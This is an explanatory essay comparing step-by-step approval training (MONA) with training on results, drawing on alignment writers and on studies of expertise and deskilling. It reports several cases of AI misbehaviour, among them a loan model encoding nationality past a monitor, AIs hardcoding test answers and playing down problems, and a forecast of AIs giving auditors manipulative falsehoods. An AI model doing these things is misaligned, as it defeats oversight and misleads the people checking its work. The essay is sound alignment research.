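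Lindner claims that MONA could produce systems well above human level, good enough to do work such as alignment research, with much less risk than training on results. The proof about experts and the experience of supervising students both make this plausible, but neither shows how far above human level such a system would get. Lindner doesn't claim that MONA could match the best AI that training on results might produce, and Byrnes expects it to fall far short.

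The more developers can trust the final score, the more they should mind the loss. In Go, the score is the result of the game, so a win counts even if nobody understands how the program achieved it. If the lidar AI's sensor passes every test for reasons that no engineer can explain, the sensor may contain a real discovery, or the AI may have exploited a gap in the tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for cases like this, where people can't tell which has happened.

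## The case that approving each step gives up frontier research

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the essay that introduced the lidar project, Byrnes agrees that step-by-step approval would make an AI safer in one respect, because training would no longer reward small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence that might grow into larger ones. But he thinks it would reduce the AI's research ability far more than MONA's inventors expect. For AI capable enough to transform society, he calls the loss "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might never do anything significant.

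Farquhar and colleagues prove in the MONA paper that if the approval for each step equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn from that point, MONA produces an AI that is optimal for the task. Looking only one step ahead in training therefore doesn't have to make the AI perform worse. The loss comes from the difference between this ideal approval and what real overseers can provide, and for an unsolved research problem, nobody knows what the best possible strategy would achieve. Byrnes argues that the difference is enormous because overseers don't know the project well enough, can't tell what the AI needs to learn, and reject good steps when they can't see the reasons for them.

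### Why an approved AI is unlike an employee

Byrnes thinks it is misleading to compare an AI trained on approval to a very capable employee who has to explain themselves to a less capable manager. Companies already work this way, and they get a lot done even though it wastes some talent. An employee who had to make every step understandable to the boss would find it annoying but could probably manage, because they would still be trying to complete the project. The AI tries only to make its next proposal look as good as possible if someone audits it, whether or not the proposal helps.

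Byrnes shows how strange this is by imagining an employee who believes, while writing an email, that the world will end just before they press Send. The boss will then read the email at the gates of heaven, judge whether sending it would have been right for the project, and send the employee to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, the email goes out, and the employee starts the next one with the same belief. The employee doesn't care whether anyone reads the email, except insofar as the boss might consider that when judging it. Even lazy or corrupt employees care more about consequences, because they know they will meet the boss next week and have a performance review in two months.

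The story assumes that training works as intended, which Byrnes doubts elsewhere in the essay. To predict an auditor's verdict, the AI has to predict what a step will lead to, so he expects it to develop some preferences about the future as well. If it came to care about the project, it would be more useful than the employee in the story. But it would also be less safe, because the training was meant to give it no stake in later results. So some of the research ability that Byrnes expects the AI to lose under the approval approach is hard to recover without making it less safe.

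How well the story fits also depends on what the AI was like before this training. A language model has already learned from human text what a sensible next step looks like. If a useful proposal and a useless one would earn the same approval, training favors neither, so it doesn't push a model that already makes useful proposals to stop. Lindner made this point to Filan about the programming experiment, saying he wouldn't have expected the model to switch to trivial tests even if they had earned as much as thorough ones. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the easiest to write.

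Byrnes expects future systems to learn mainly by reinforcement, much as a human brain learns over a lifetime, and warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

### What the overseer doesn't know about the project

Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers the steel. This may be an excellent question, because the AI might have found, after weeks of calculation, that one joint will crack if the bolts are slightly too brittle. But Byrnes points out that an auditor would need to know a great deal about this design, aerospace engineering and metallurgy to tell whether the email would waste the supplier's time.

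He expects a project supervised this way to go worse than if the boss did all the work herself, unless each audit repeats much of what the AI has done so far. This doesn't contradict the MONA paper's proof that an AI can do at least as well as the expert who approves its steps, because the proof assumes that the expert can accurately estimate how the project would go after each step. An overseer who doesn't know why the bolts matter can't make that estimate.

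In an online discussion of MONA, a participant suggested that training AIs to operate a computer this way would produce actions that looked good to the judges but accomplished nothing. Rohin Shah, another of the method's inventors, answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link. But the overseer can see the task's history, so they should then approve going back and then clicking the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient, but it would still book the table.

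Shah would also show the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opened after a click. This slightly relaxes the rule that approval must not depend on what a step caused. The exception seems reasonable because a plan that needs many steps to succeed would rarely have succeeded by that point.

The history helps less with the aircraft design. Anyone can see from a few web pages whether an agent has booked a table, but the record of the design could run to thousands of pages, and a mistake might not become obvious for months. Shah was also discussing an AI weaker than people, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on results.

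Larger steps would help more. Shah suggested that if an AI's basic actions are single clicks, a step should contain perhaps a hundred of them. The overseer of the aircraft project could judge two weeks of work on the joint, including the calculation that led to the question about tempering. The email would then make sense to the overseer, although the AI would have more room to cheat within the step. Larger steps help only if the overseer can still judge the whole step, and some research may draw on years of accumulated experience that nobody can divide into pieces small enough to judge.

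Overseers could also take the time to learn about the project. In the version Byrnes describes, they audit only a small fraction of the steps, so they can spend a long time on each. Suppose a project has 10,000 steps, the overseers audit 1% of them, and each audit takes an engineer three weeks, mostly spent catching up on the project. The hundred audits would take 300 weeks, or about six years of one person's work. That would add a lot to the work of developing a cheap lidar sensor but very little to that of developing an airliner. But a hundred verdicts might be too few to teach the AI much, so the overseers would probably need to audit many projects.

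### Steps taken in order to learn

Much of research is finding things out, and Byrnes thinks an AI that needs approval for each step would be especially bad at choosing how to do this. In his example, the lidar AI says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for one type of laser pulse. It proposes spending $225 on the American safety standard for lasers, which would answer the question.

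The purchase is useful only if the AI is uncertain. The AI may have already worked out the rule from other documents, and say it is unsure because cautious proposals score well. The auditor can ask whether they would be uncertain themselves, but this is a poor guide to what the AI knows. The AI has worked on the project for longer and may have learned things the auditor hasn't. The auditor has more time to think about this one step, so something that confuses the AI may be obvious to them. Training would therefore favour purchases and experiments that seem likely to help a confused AI, which may not be the ones that would help this AI.

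Overseers could reward the AI for reporting its uncertainty honestly if they could read that uncertainty from its internal workings, but Byrnes assumes that they can't. They could also ask the AI to record the probability it gives each possible result before it runs an experiment. An AI that regularly gave 99% to the correct result would be learning very little from its experiments. But it could understate its confidence, and penalising it for a suspiciously good record would make its training depend on results again.

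The problem is less serious when nobody knows the answer. If no one has tested how long a new type of laser lasts, the overseer shares the AI's uncertainty and can see what a test would add. The overseer would still have to decide whether that test is the most important one to run next. The AI might suspect the laser's mounting instead, because of a pattern in hundreds of earlier measurements, and have trouble explaining why. The overseer could give the AI a small budget for experiments it doesn't have to justify, and would lose little if its suspicions were wrong. That budget wouldn't cover an expensive experiment, though.

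### Good steps with reasons people can't see

The third cost Byrnes describes is the loss of actions like AlphaGo's move 37. He quotes expert players who said that if they had played like the program, "our teachers would slap our wrists". In his view, approval rules out such actions because it prevents the AI from using an understanding of the world that its supervisor lacks. Long audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

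This is true of actions that depend entirely on what the overseer can't understand. But an AI can often use private knowledge to choose among actions that look reasonable for other reasons. Suppose it predicts that one of five similar laser designs will work, but can't explain why. If all five look equally promising to the overseer, the AI could propose that one without losing any approval. But if it cared only about the next audit, it would have no incentive to do so. Whether it proposed that design would depend on habits and preferences it acquired elsewhere in its training.

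Lindner told Filan that a team of experts who debated a surprising Go move at length might approve it even if a single expert would reject it. Random errors in approval did much less harm in the box-pushing game than he had expected, but he thinks a systematic bias could be worse. He hopes people will correct such a bias when someone points it out, for example if the AI shows that another choice would have been better a few steps later. He acknowledges that approval could fail if people saw this and still didn't change their minds.

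Developers could also try to recover some of these steps by counting a few later rewards as well as approval in training. This may not increase ability, because Lindner notes that looking further ahead sometimes makes an AI worse, as in the example where counting two steps led to a final score of −91 and counting one led to 91. His team looked for a general condition that would exclude such cases and found none that satisfied them. Filan suggested requiring that each reward depend mainly on the one before it. A project's state after two years would then predict its state after ten better than its state after one year would.

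Research doesn't always meet this condition. A new battery might perform better than others for the first two hundred charges and then fail at five hundred. An AI trained on the early results would learn to make batteries like this, whereas a chemist who knew why the material degrades could reject it before anyone built a battery with it. Training on the complete results would avoid the mistake, but results for a product that has to last fifteen years would arrive too late. Byrnes's rival, Team B, would therefore often have to choose between a person's forecast and an early measurement that might be misleading.

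Approval can also make training more efficient. Lindner reports that in some experiments, AIs trained with MONA found good first steps more easily and then spent more of their attempts exploring what could follow. AIs trained this way may therefore learn faster at first, even if the method eventually limits what they can achieve.

### One useful proposal in a million

According to Byrnes, an audit must be able to find a good proposal among 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look similar but wouldn't advance the project. Confirming that a good proposal is good isn't enough, he argues, because the AI is looking for whatever will score best. If a useless proposal scores higher than the good one, training will favour it.

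The standard is as hard to meet as he suggests. Suppose that an audit's scores for useless proposals follow a bell curve, and that the one useful proposal scores three standard deviations higher on average, with the same random variation. Even with an audit this good, the useful proposal would come first out of a thousand about 41% of the time and first out of a million about 3.5% of the time.

Overseers can do better by auditing twice. The first audit would rank the useful proposal among the top thousand out of a million about 46% of the time. If a second audit of those thousand were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the overseers would choose the useful proposal about 19% of the time. Further audits would help too, though the same people are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

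Most research also offers more than one useful next step. Suppose, for example, that the true value of a million proposals follows a bell curve and the overseer picks the one they score highest. The table shows how good that proposal is on average, depending on how closely the overseer's scores correlate with true value.

| Correlation between score and true value | Average value of the top-scored proposal, in standard deviations above the mean |
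|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 (no judgement) | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the selected proposal would be expected to be 2.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 99% of the others. But a perfect judge could expect to find one as good among only 80 proposals, so most of the benefit of generating a million is lost.

How much this matters depends on how useful the very best proposals are. If usefulness rises steadily with each standard deviation, the overseer keeps half the possible gain. If only the few best proposals would lead to a new kind of laser and the rest would improve the old one, the overseer will usually miss the discovery. Byrnes's standard describes the second case, which probably fits some breakthroughs well but not most everyday research.

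The calculation also assumes that the overseer's errors stay the same as the AI learns. Even then, the winning proposal is chosen more because the overseer overrates it than because it is good. At a correlation of 0.5, its value is 2.4 standard deviations above average, but the overseer's error in its favor is 4.2 above average. An AI rewarded for such proposals will learn what makes people overrate them. If it learned to double the spread of the overseer's errors, the correlation would drop to about 0.28 and the average value of the winner to 1.3. If it also neglected the substance of its proposals to make them more persuasive, the winner could be worse than average.

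Byrnes expects that the AI would begin by explaining why its steps are worthwhile, and that its explanations would gradually become more elaborate and then manipulative, with outright falsehoods wherever the auditors couldn't check. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape, but such manipulation would still make approval less useful for choosing research.

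Poor approval can also teach the AI too little. Heath suggests this may explain why, in the experiment with learned overseers, the AI never cheated but seldom did its task. The approval may have been so noisy that it discouraged both cheating and the intended behaviour. If so, the experiment shows what happens when an overseer gives almost no useful guidance, but it is weak evidence of how much worse the AI would do with an overseer who understands part of the work.

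### What training on results loses

Byrnes's comparison with Team B, which trains its AI without approval, is fair only if Team B's higher scores reflect better work. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment on loan decisions shows how much scores and the quality of the work can differ.

A language model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that gave any hint of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably or more critically depending on nationality. The monitor almost never noticed, and the model's decisions were nearly perfect according to the data. The model trained with MONA did about as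 well as possible without using nationality.

The model trained with MONA's approval scored nearly 30 percentage points lower than the ordinary model. The designers lost nothing of value, because the ordinary model's advantage came from using nationality, which they didn't want it to do. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, and the score of the model trained with MONA barely changed.

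Similar cheating is now common outside such experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely writing programs that contain the expected answers to tests, training models on their test data, and playing down problems in their work. Some of the damage may be hard to trace. A programming agent trained on speed might learn to leave out error checks, and its developers might blame the later failures on bad luck. An agent trained on approval could look slower in every test and still produce software that failed less often.

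This reduces the disadvantage of approval most where scores are least reliable. The reply is weak in mathematics, where a program can check a complete proof, so Team B's AI can't easily get credit for a false one. Team B could also improve its tests whenever it caught its AI cheating, and the remaining cheating would then do less harm. Byrnes thought in 2023 that requiring approval might not reduce the performance of the AIs of the time, and might even improve it, because they weren't very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. He expected it to reduce performance greatly as AIs got better at both.

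### Whether the two sides have changed their minds

Byrnes has not withdrawn the argument. In 2025 he added the name MONA to his essay and left the three drawbacks unchanged. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), an essay about why AIs might secretly work against their developers, he rules out MONA mainly "for capabilities reasons" and refers readers back to those drawbacks. He revised this later essay several times up to January 2026 without changing that judgement. After comments from Shah, he gave less emphasis to his other concern, that a method meant to produce only short-term aims might accidentally produce long-term ones.

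In the later essay, Byrnes also gives approval some credit. Like Lindner, he sees a resemblance between MONA and training on human ratings, and he thinks this resemblance limits how much today's models seek long-term power. Training on automatically checkable rewards has had some of the same features, but he warns that it may lose them as researchers continue to give up safety for ability.

His estimate depends on what kind of AI will do the research. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded after Claude Code's abilities had surprised the interviewer, he still expects a later generation of AI that works more like a brain. If language models do most frontier research instead, the habits they learn from human text should make them more useful than the employee who expects the world to end, when humans must approve each step. Byrnes also wrote in 2023 that he was "pretty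 concerned" that his objections had good answers he hadn't looked for hard enough.

MONA's inventors haven't moved towards his view. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that approval might even improve performance in the near future. The first realistic experiments may overstate how much approval reduces performance, because giving good approval is a skill that few people have practised.

A participant in the discussion with Shah asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it could produce capable agents. Shah, who works for one of them, declined to speculate about their reasons but doubted that any of them had found every useful method. Their failure to adopt MONA is therefore only weak evidence that it gives up too much, especially since its inventors advise against using it yet.

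## What the growth of expertise shows: learning from results, from teachers and from machines

Human experts are another source of evidence about what approval can teach. Surgeons, violinists and physicists improve partly by seeing how their own attempts turn out, and partly by listening to people who judge those attempts. MONA trains an AI mostly on judgement. If people can reach the top of a field mostly through other people's judgement, an AI might be able to as well, but if they can't, Byrnes's estimate of the loss becomes more plausible. The evidence also bears on overseers, who have to develop their own judgement and keep it while an AI does the work.

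### When experience leads to good judgement

Psychologists long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had studied experts who were confident and often wrong. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what an expert notices now is a good guide to what happens later, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities.

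Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched groups of soldiers tackle an obstacle and predicted which of them would make good officers. He and his colleagues felt sure of their predictions, and they felt just as sure about the next group even after reports from the officer school showed that the predictions were little better than guesses.

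An overseer who approves research could easily be in the same position. A fire commander often sees within minutes whether a decision worked, but a researcher who follows four projects a year to the end sees only 120 outcomes in a thirty-year career, and the field will have changed a lot in that time. Overseers' forecasts are therefore probably least reliable for slow and unusual projects, which include much frontier research. But an AI trained on the results of such projects would also have few to learn from.

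The best-known study of how people reach the top of a field is *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993). They asked three groups of ten violinists at a music academy in West Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By eighteen, the best group had practised for about 7,400 hours, the good group for 5,300 and the future music teachers for 3,400. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in ability, even among elite performers, closely follow the amount of deliberate practice, meaning demanding exercises designed to improve performance.

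Later research found a smaller role for practice. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 results from studies of more than 11,000 people. Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. (A correction in 2018 changed these figures slightly.) A share of 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and 1% to a correlation of only 0.1. Some of the remaining variance is presumably measurement error, as the same group noted in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (2016). The low figure for professions may partly reflect how hard it is to count hours of practice in an office. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because professional work often gives slow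 or ambiguous feedback.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with interviewers who didn't know which group each player belonged to. They did not find that players at each higher level of skill had practised more. The players thought exercises designed by a teacher were less relevant to improving than practising alone, and the hours they spent on those exercises predicted their performance no better than the hours they practised alone.

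This is mild evidence against the importance of a teacher's guidance. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a teacher's judgement from the effect of seeing results. A violinist who practises alone hears a wrong note immediately, but may recognise it as wrong only because a teacher once pointed out the same mistake.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Some of what experts learn never reaches their publications. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser after its invention in Quebec. Nobody succeeded using only written sources, or with advice from an intermediary who had not built one.

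Collins later explained one of the reasons in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser had a heavy capacitor that had to be close to the top electrode, because a long lead between them had too much inductance, which slows the surge of current. People who had visited a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor up. People who had only the circuit diagram put it on the bench, as anyone would, and their lasers didn't work.

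The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. A lack of it can delay research. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2001) thinks this was partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

An overseer who had never built the laser would probably have approved putting the capacitor on the bench, since this matched the diagram. Only the result revealed the mistake. Under MONA, the AI and its overseer can consider that result when deciding what to try next, so the project could still succeed. But unless a single step included both building and testing the laser, training would not reward the AI for the layout that worked. The AI would learn to start later projects with that layout only if the overseer learned from the failure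 and began to approve the layout, or if someone wrote down what had gone wrong.

An AI could also acquire tacit knowledge of its own. It might then propose the raised capacitor without being able to explain why, and an overseer with the same diagram would think the metal frame was unnecessary.

### What Go programs learned from results

AlphaGo's move 37 shows how judgement learned from results can differ from judgement learned from people. DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of strong human players. It trained another on games the program had played against itself, to estimate which side would win from any position. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play move 37 at about one in ten thousand, but it played the move because a search that relied heavily on the second network rated it the best available.

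But the one-in-ten-thousand figure exaggerates how hard it would have been to get the move approved. It is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, and Lee Sedol took the move seriously after AlphaGo played it.

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

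Copying people was therefore a worse way to learn Go than learning from results. Learning from an overseer's approval might not be worse by the same amount, because an overseer can approve a move that no expert has played. The experiment Filan suggested, in which a program would learn Go from a strong amateur's approval, would be a much fairer test of that method.

Research also yields results far more slowly than Go does. If each prototype of the lidar sensor took a month to build and test, a laboratory building one at a time would need about 400,000 years to get 4.9 million results. An AI could run simulations much faster, but it would also learn any mistakes in them.

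Learning from results can still produce ideas that people recognise. AlphaZero learned chess this way, without seeing any human games, yet researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity in its network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. This is encouraging for overseers, but it reveals little about the parts of the network's activity that don't match any human concept.

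### What teachers contribute

Most champions have had teachers who couldn't beat them. Toni Nadal had no notable career as a tennis professional, but he coached his nephew Rafael from early childhood until 2017, by which time Rafael had won 16 Grand Slam singles titles. *Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) reports that elite performers start supervised practice at a very young age and keep up high daily amounts of it for more than a decade.

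A coach who plays worse than the pupil can still see faults that the pupil can't feel, and may know from earlier pupils which exercises help. But Rafael Nadal also played hundreds of professional matches, and the scores didn't depend on the opinion of his uncle and coach, Toni. Toni could use the same scores to find out when his advice was wrong. Examples like this show that a weaker judge can help someone who also learns from results, but not how far the pupil would get on the judge's opinion alone.

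Scientific training is a closer comparison with human approval of each step, since advisers judge many of their students' experiments before anyone runs them. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied nearly 40,000 scientists who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They compared students whose mentors later won a prize with similar students whose mentors had comparable records at the time but never won one. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field.

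These mentors had not yet won their prizes, so the prizes can't have attracted better students. Ma and colleagues think the mentors passed on an unusual skill in creating and communicating outstanding research. This skill would be tacit knowledge, since their publication records didn't distinguish them from other mentors. But some of the difference may arise because students noticed qualities in these mentors that the records don't capture, and because having a famous former adviser probably helps a scientist later on.

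The most successful students worked on original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This could mean that a good adviser teaches a general sense of what is worth doing, which students can apply to subjects the adviser knows little about. If an AI could learn the same thing from approval, it might also do good research outside its overseers' expertise. But it could also mean that students do their best work once they no longer need anyone's permission, or that the ablest students are the most independent. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, and only the first would favor step-by-step approval.

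Having more than one supervisor may help too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had trained with both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. Those who combined their two mentors' different expertise in their own work were more likely to succeed. An AI could similarly learn from an optics specialist and a car engineer and design a sensor that neither could have designed, although each might be able to judge only half of the design.

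### What people have learned from machines

Since AlphaGo, professional Go players have been able to study programs stronger than any person. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals played better and more often made moves that nobody had recorded before.

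Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" players' decisions. The program that scored the moves was similar to those the players had been studying, so memorising openings would have raised their scores. Still, professionals clearly adopted ideas they had previously dismissed. For example, teachers used to discourage invading the corner early at the 3-3 point, because this strengthens the opponent outside the corner. The invasion became common after AlphaGo played it in 2017.

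In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas taken directly from AlphaZero's network. They looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

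| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. There was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

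The study also gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The test with the weaker version removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many of the removed concepts were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to only one position, but some may have been useful ideas that were hard to teach.

One of the puzzles resembles an overseer's task. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a sensible square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight and provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat afterward to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened the black king's position, which let White give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Once the grandmaster saw these calculations, they agreed that AlphaZero's move was clever. A short explanation can therefore be enough for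 an expert to appreciate a step they had missed, at least when they already know that it comes from a much stronger player.

Experts can see the right step and still not choose it. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but picked another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies, even though they had learned the concept. Overseers with the same habit would reject some good proposals even after understanding them.

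In both games, people learned from programs that had already proved their strength. Go professionals started to invade at the 3-3 point after seeing AlphaGo win, and the grandmasters studied solutions they had good reason to believe were correct. Step-by-step approval reverses this order, since the overseer must accept an idea before anyone knows whether it works. If AlphaGo had needed Go professionals to approve each of its moves in 2015, they would probably have rejected the early invasions, and the games that later convinced them would not have taken place.

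Overseers could get some of the benefit of hindsight by letting an AI try unfamiliar ideas where mistakes do little harm. The lidar AI might test a hundred unusual designs in simulation, and engineers could study the successful ones before deciding whether to pay for forty prototypes. This would work best in fields with accurate simulations, and overseers would have to spend a lot of time learning from the AI.

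### Whether overseers stay expert

Overseers may also lose skills if an AI does the work they used to do. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

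The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation or other differences between patients could still explain the result. A study by Okumura and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, and an editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

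The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. If the AI did cause the decline, they may have got used to waiting for its marks and searched less carefully without them. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but an overseer who had it would be poor at catching mistakes that the AI doesn't mark.

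Programmers face the related problem of learning to judge code they didn't write. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a Python library that was new to all of them. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used AI for the tasks scored 4.15 points lower, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The developers who worked without AI had run into more errors, so they had more practice fixing them.

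Quiz scores varied a lot with how developers used the assistant. Seven developers asked it only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors and averaged 65%. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%, although they took the longest. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who scored well may already have been better at learning.

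*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in 55 first-year students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% for their code, compared with 69% for the others. But they answered fewer questions about the work correctly, both straight afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Some of these questions were about details of the programs the students had submitted, which favoured those who had written more of the code themselves.

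An AI tutor that withholds answers doesn't necessarily help people learn more. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a study by Bassner and colleagues that compared working without AI, with a general chatbot, and with a tutor that gave advice but not solutions. Both AI groups got better exercise scores, but neither learned more than the group without AI. Results were worse in school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of about a thousand students in which those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

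AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay without help a week later.

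*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes the most encouraging case for overseers, a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures. Overseers could train in a similar way, by predicting the results of old experiments and having an AI explain their mistakes.

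Most of these trials studied beginners, and AI may affect experienced people differently. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces. A pattern of practice that may indicate reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement in most users, but not in those connected to elite contest teams, who must qualify without AI. Organisations could likewise require overseers to pass regular tests without AI, which would at least reveal a decline in their skills.

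Approving an AI's steps could either preserve overseers' skills or erode them. An overseer who questions the AI about each proposal learns in much the same way as the developers who asked conceptual questions, while one who glances at the proposal and approves it is closer to the developers who handed over all their work. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer and fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which suggests that overseers with many steps to approve will tend to approve them at a glance.

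Even careful overseers could have trouble training their successors. Today's senior engineers learned to judge designs by making and fixing their own. If AI takes over that work, the next generation will have read many proposals but may never have had to find out why a laser didn't fire.

### How much of this applies to training an AI

None of these studies tests approval on its own, because people always have some other way to learn. A student whose adviser approves a bad experiment still sees it fail, and usually cares. MONA deliberately prevents an AI from learning from such outcomes in training. The successes of coaches and mentors therefore make approval look more powerful than it would be if learners had nothing else.

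In other ways, an AI has an advantage over any student. A language model has been trained on the published results of centuries of research, including many accounts of failed experiments. It can also get far more feedback. An adviser might comment on a student's plans a few hundred times during a doctorate, but a model trained to imitate the adviser's judgments could assess millions of the AI's proposals. The AI might then learn the adviser's taste and prejudices more thoroughly than any student has.

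An AI can also learn from results indirectly, through its overseers. Engineers who have watched many lasers fail will judge proposals better, and an AI trained on their approval will make better proposals. But the AI's judgement can then improve only as fast as its overseers learn, and in a new field they may have little experience to pass on. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this limitation because it could learn directly from the result of every game it finished.

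Overseers who learn from an AI's past projects also have to know why those projects succeeded. If the lidar AI's narrow test plans have regularly led to sensors that passed, an engineer who studied only that record might conclude that narrow plans are efficient and start approving them in good faith. MONA would then reward the first half of the cheat, even though nobody had graded a plan by its own result. Projects that people carried out themselves are safer to learn from, but there will be fewer of them when AI leads the research.

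## Whether a weaker judge can recognise good research

Step-by-step approval depends on overseers recognising good work that they couldn't have done themselves. In some tasks they can. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku, however hard it was to solve, and the program Lean can check proofs that it could not have found. Both tasks have exact rules for a correct answer, and the judge has the whole answer to check.

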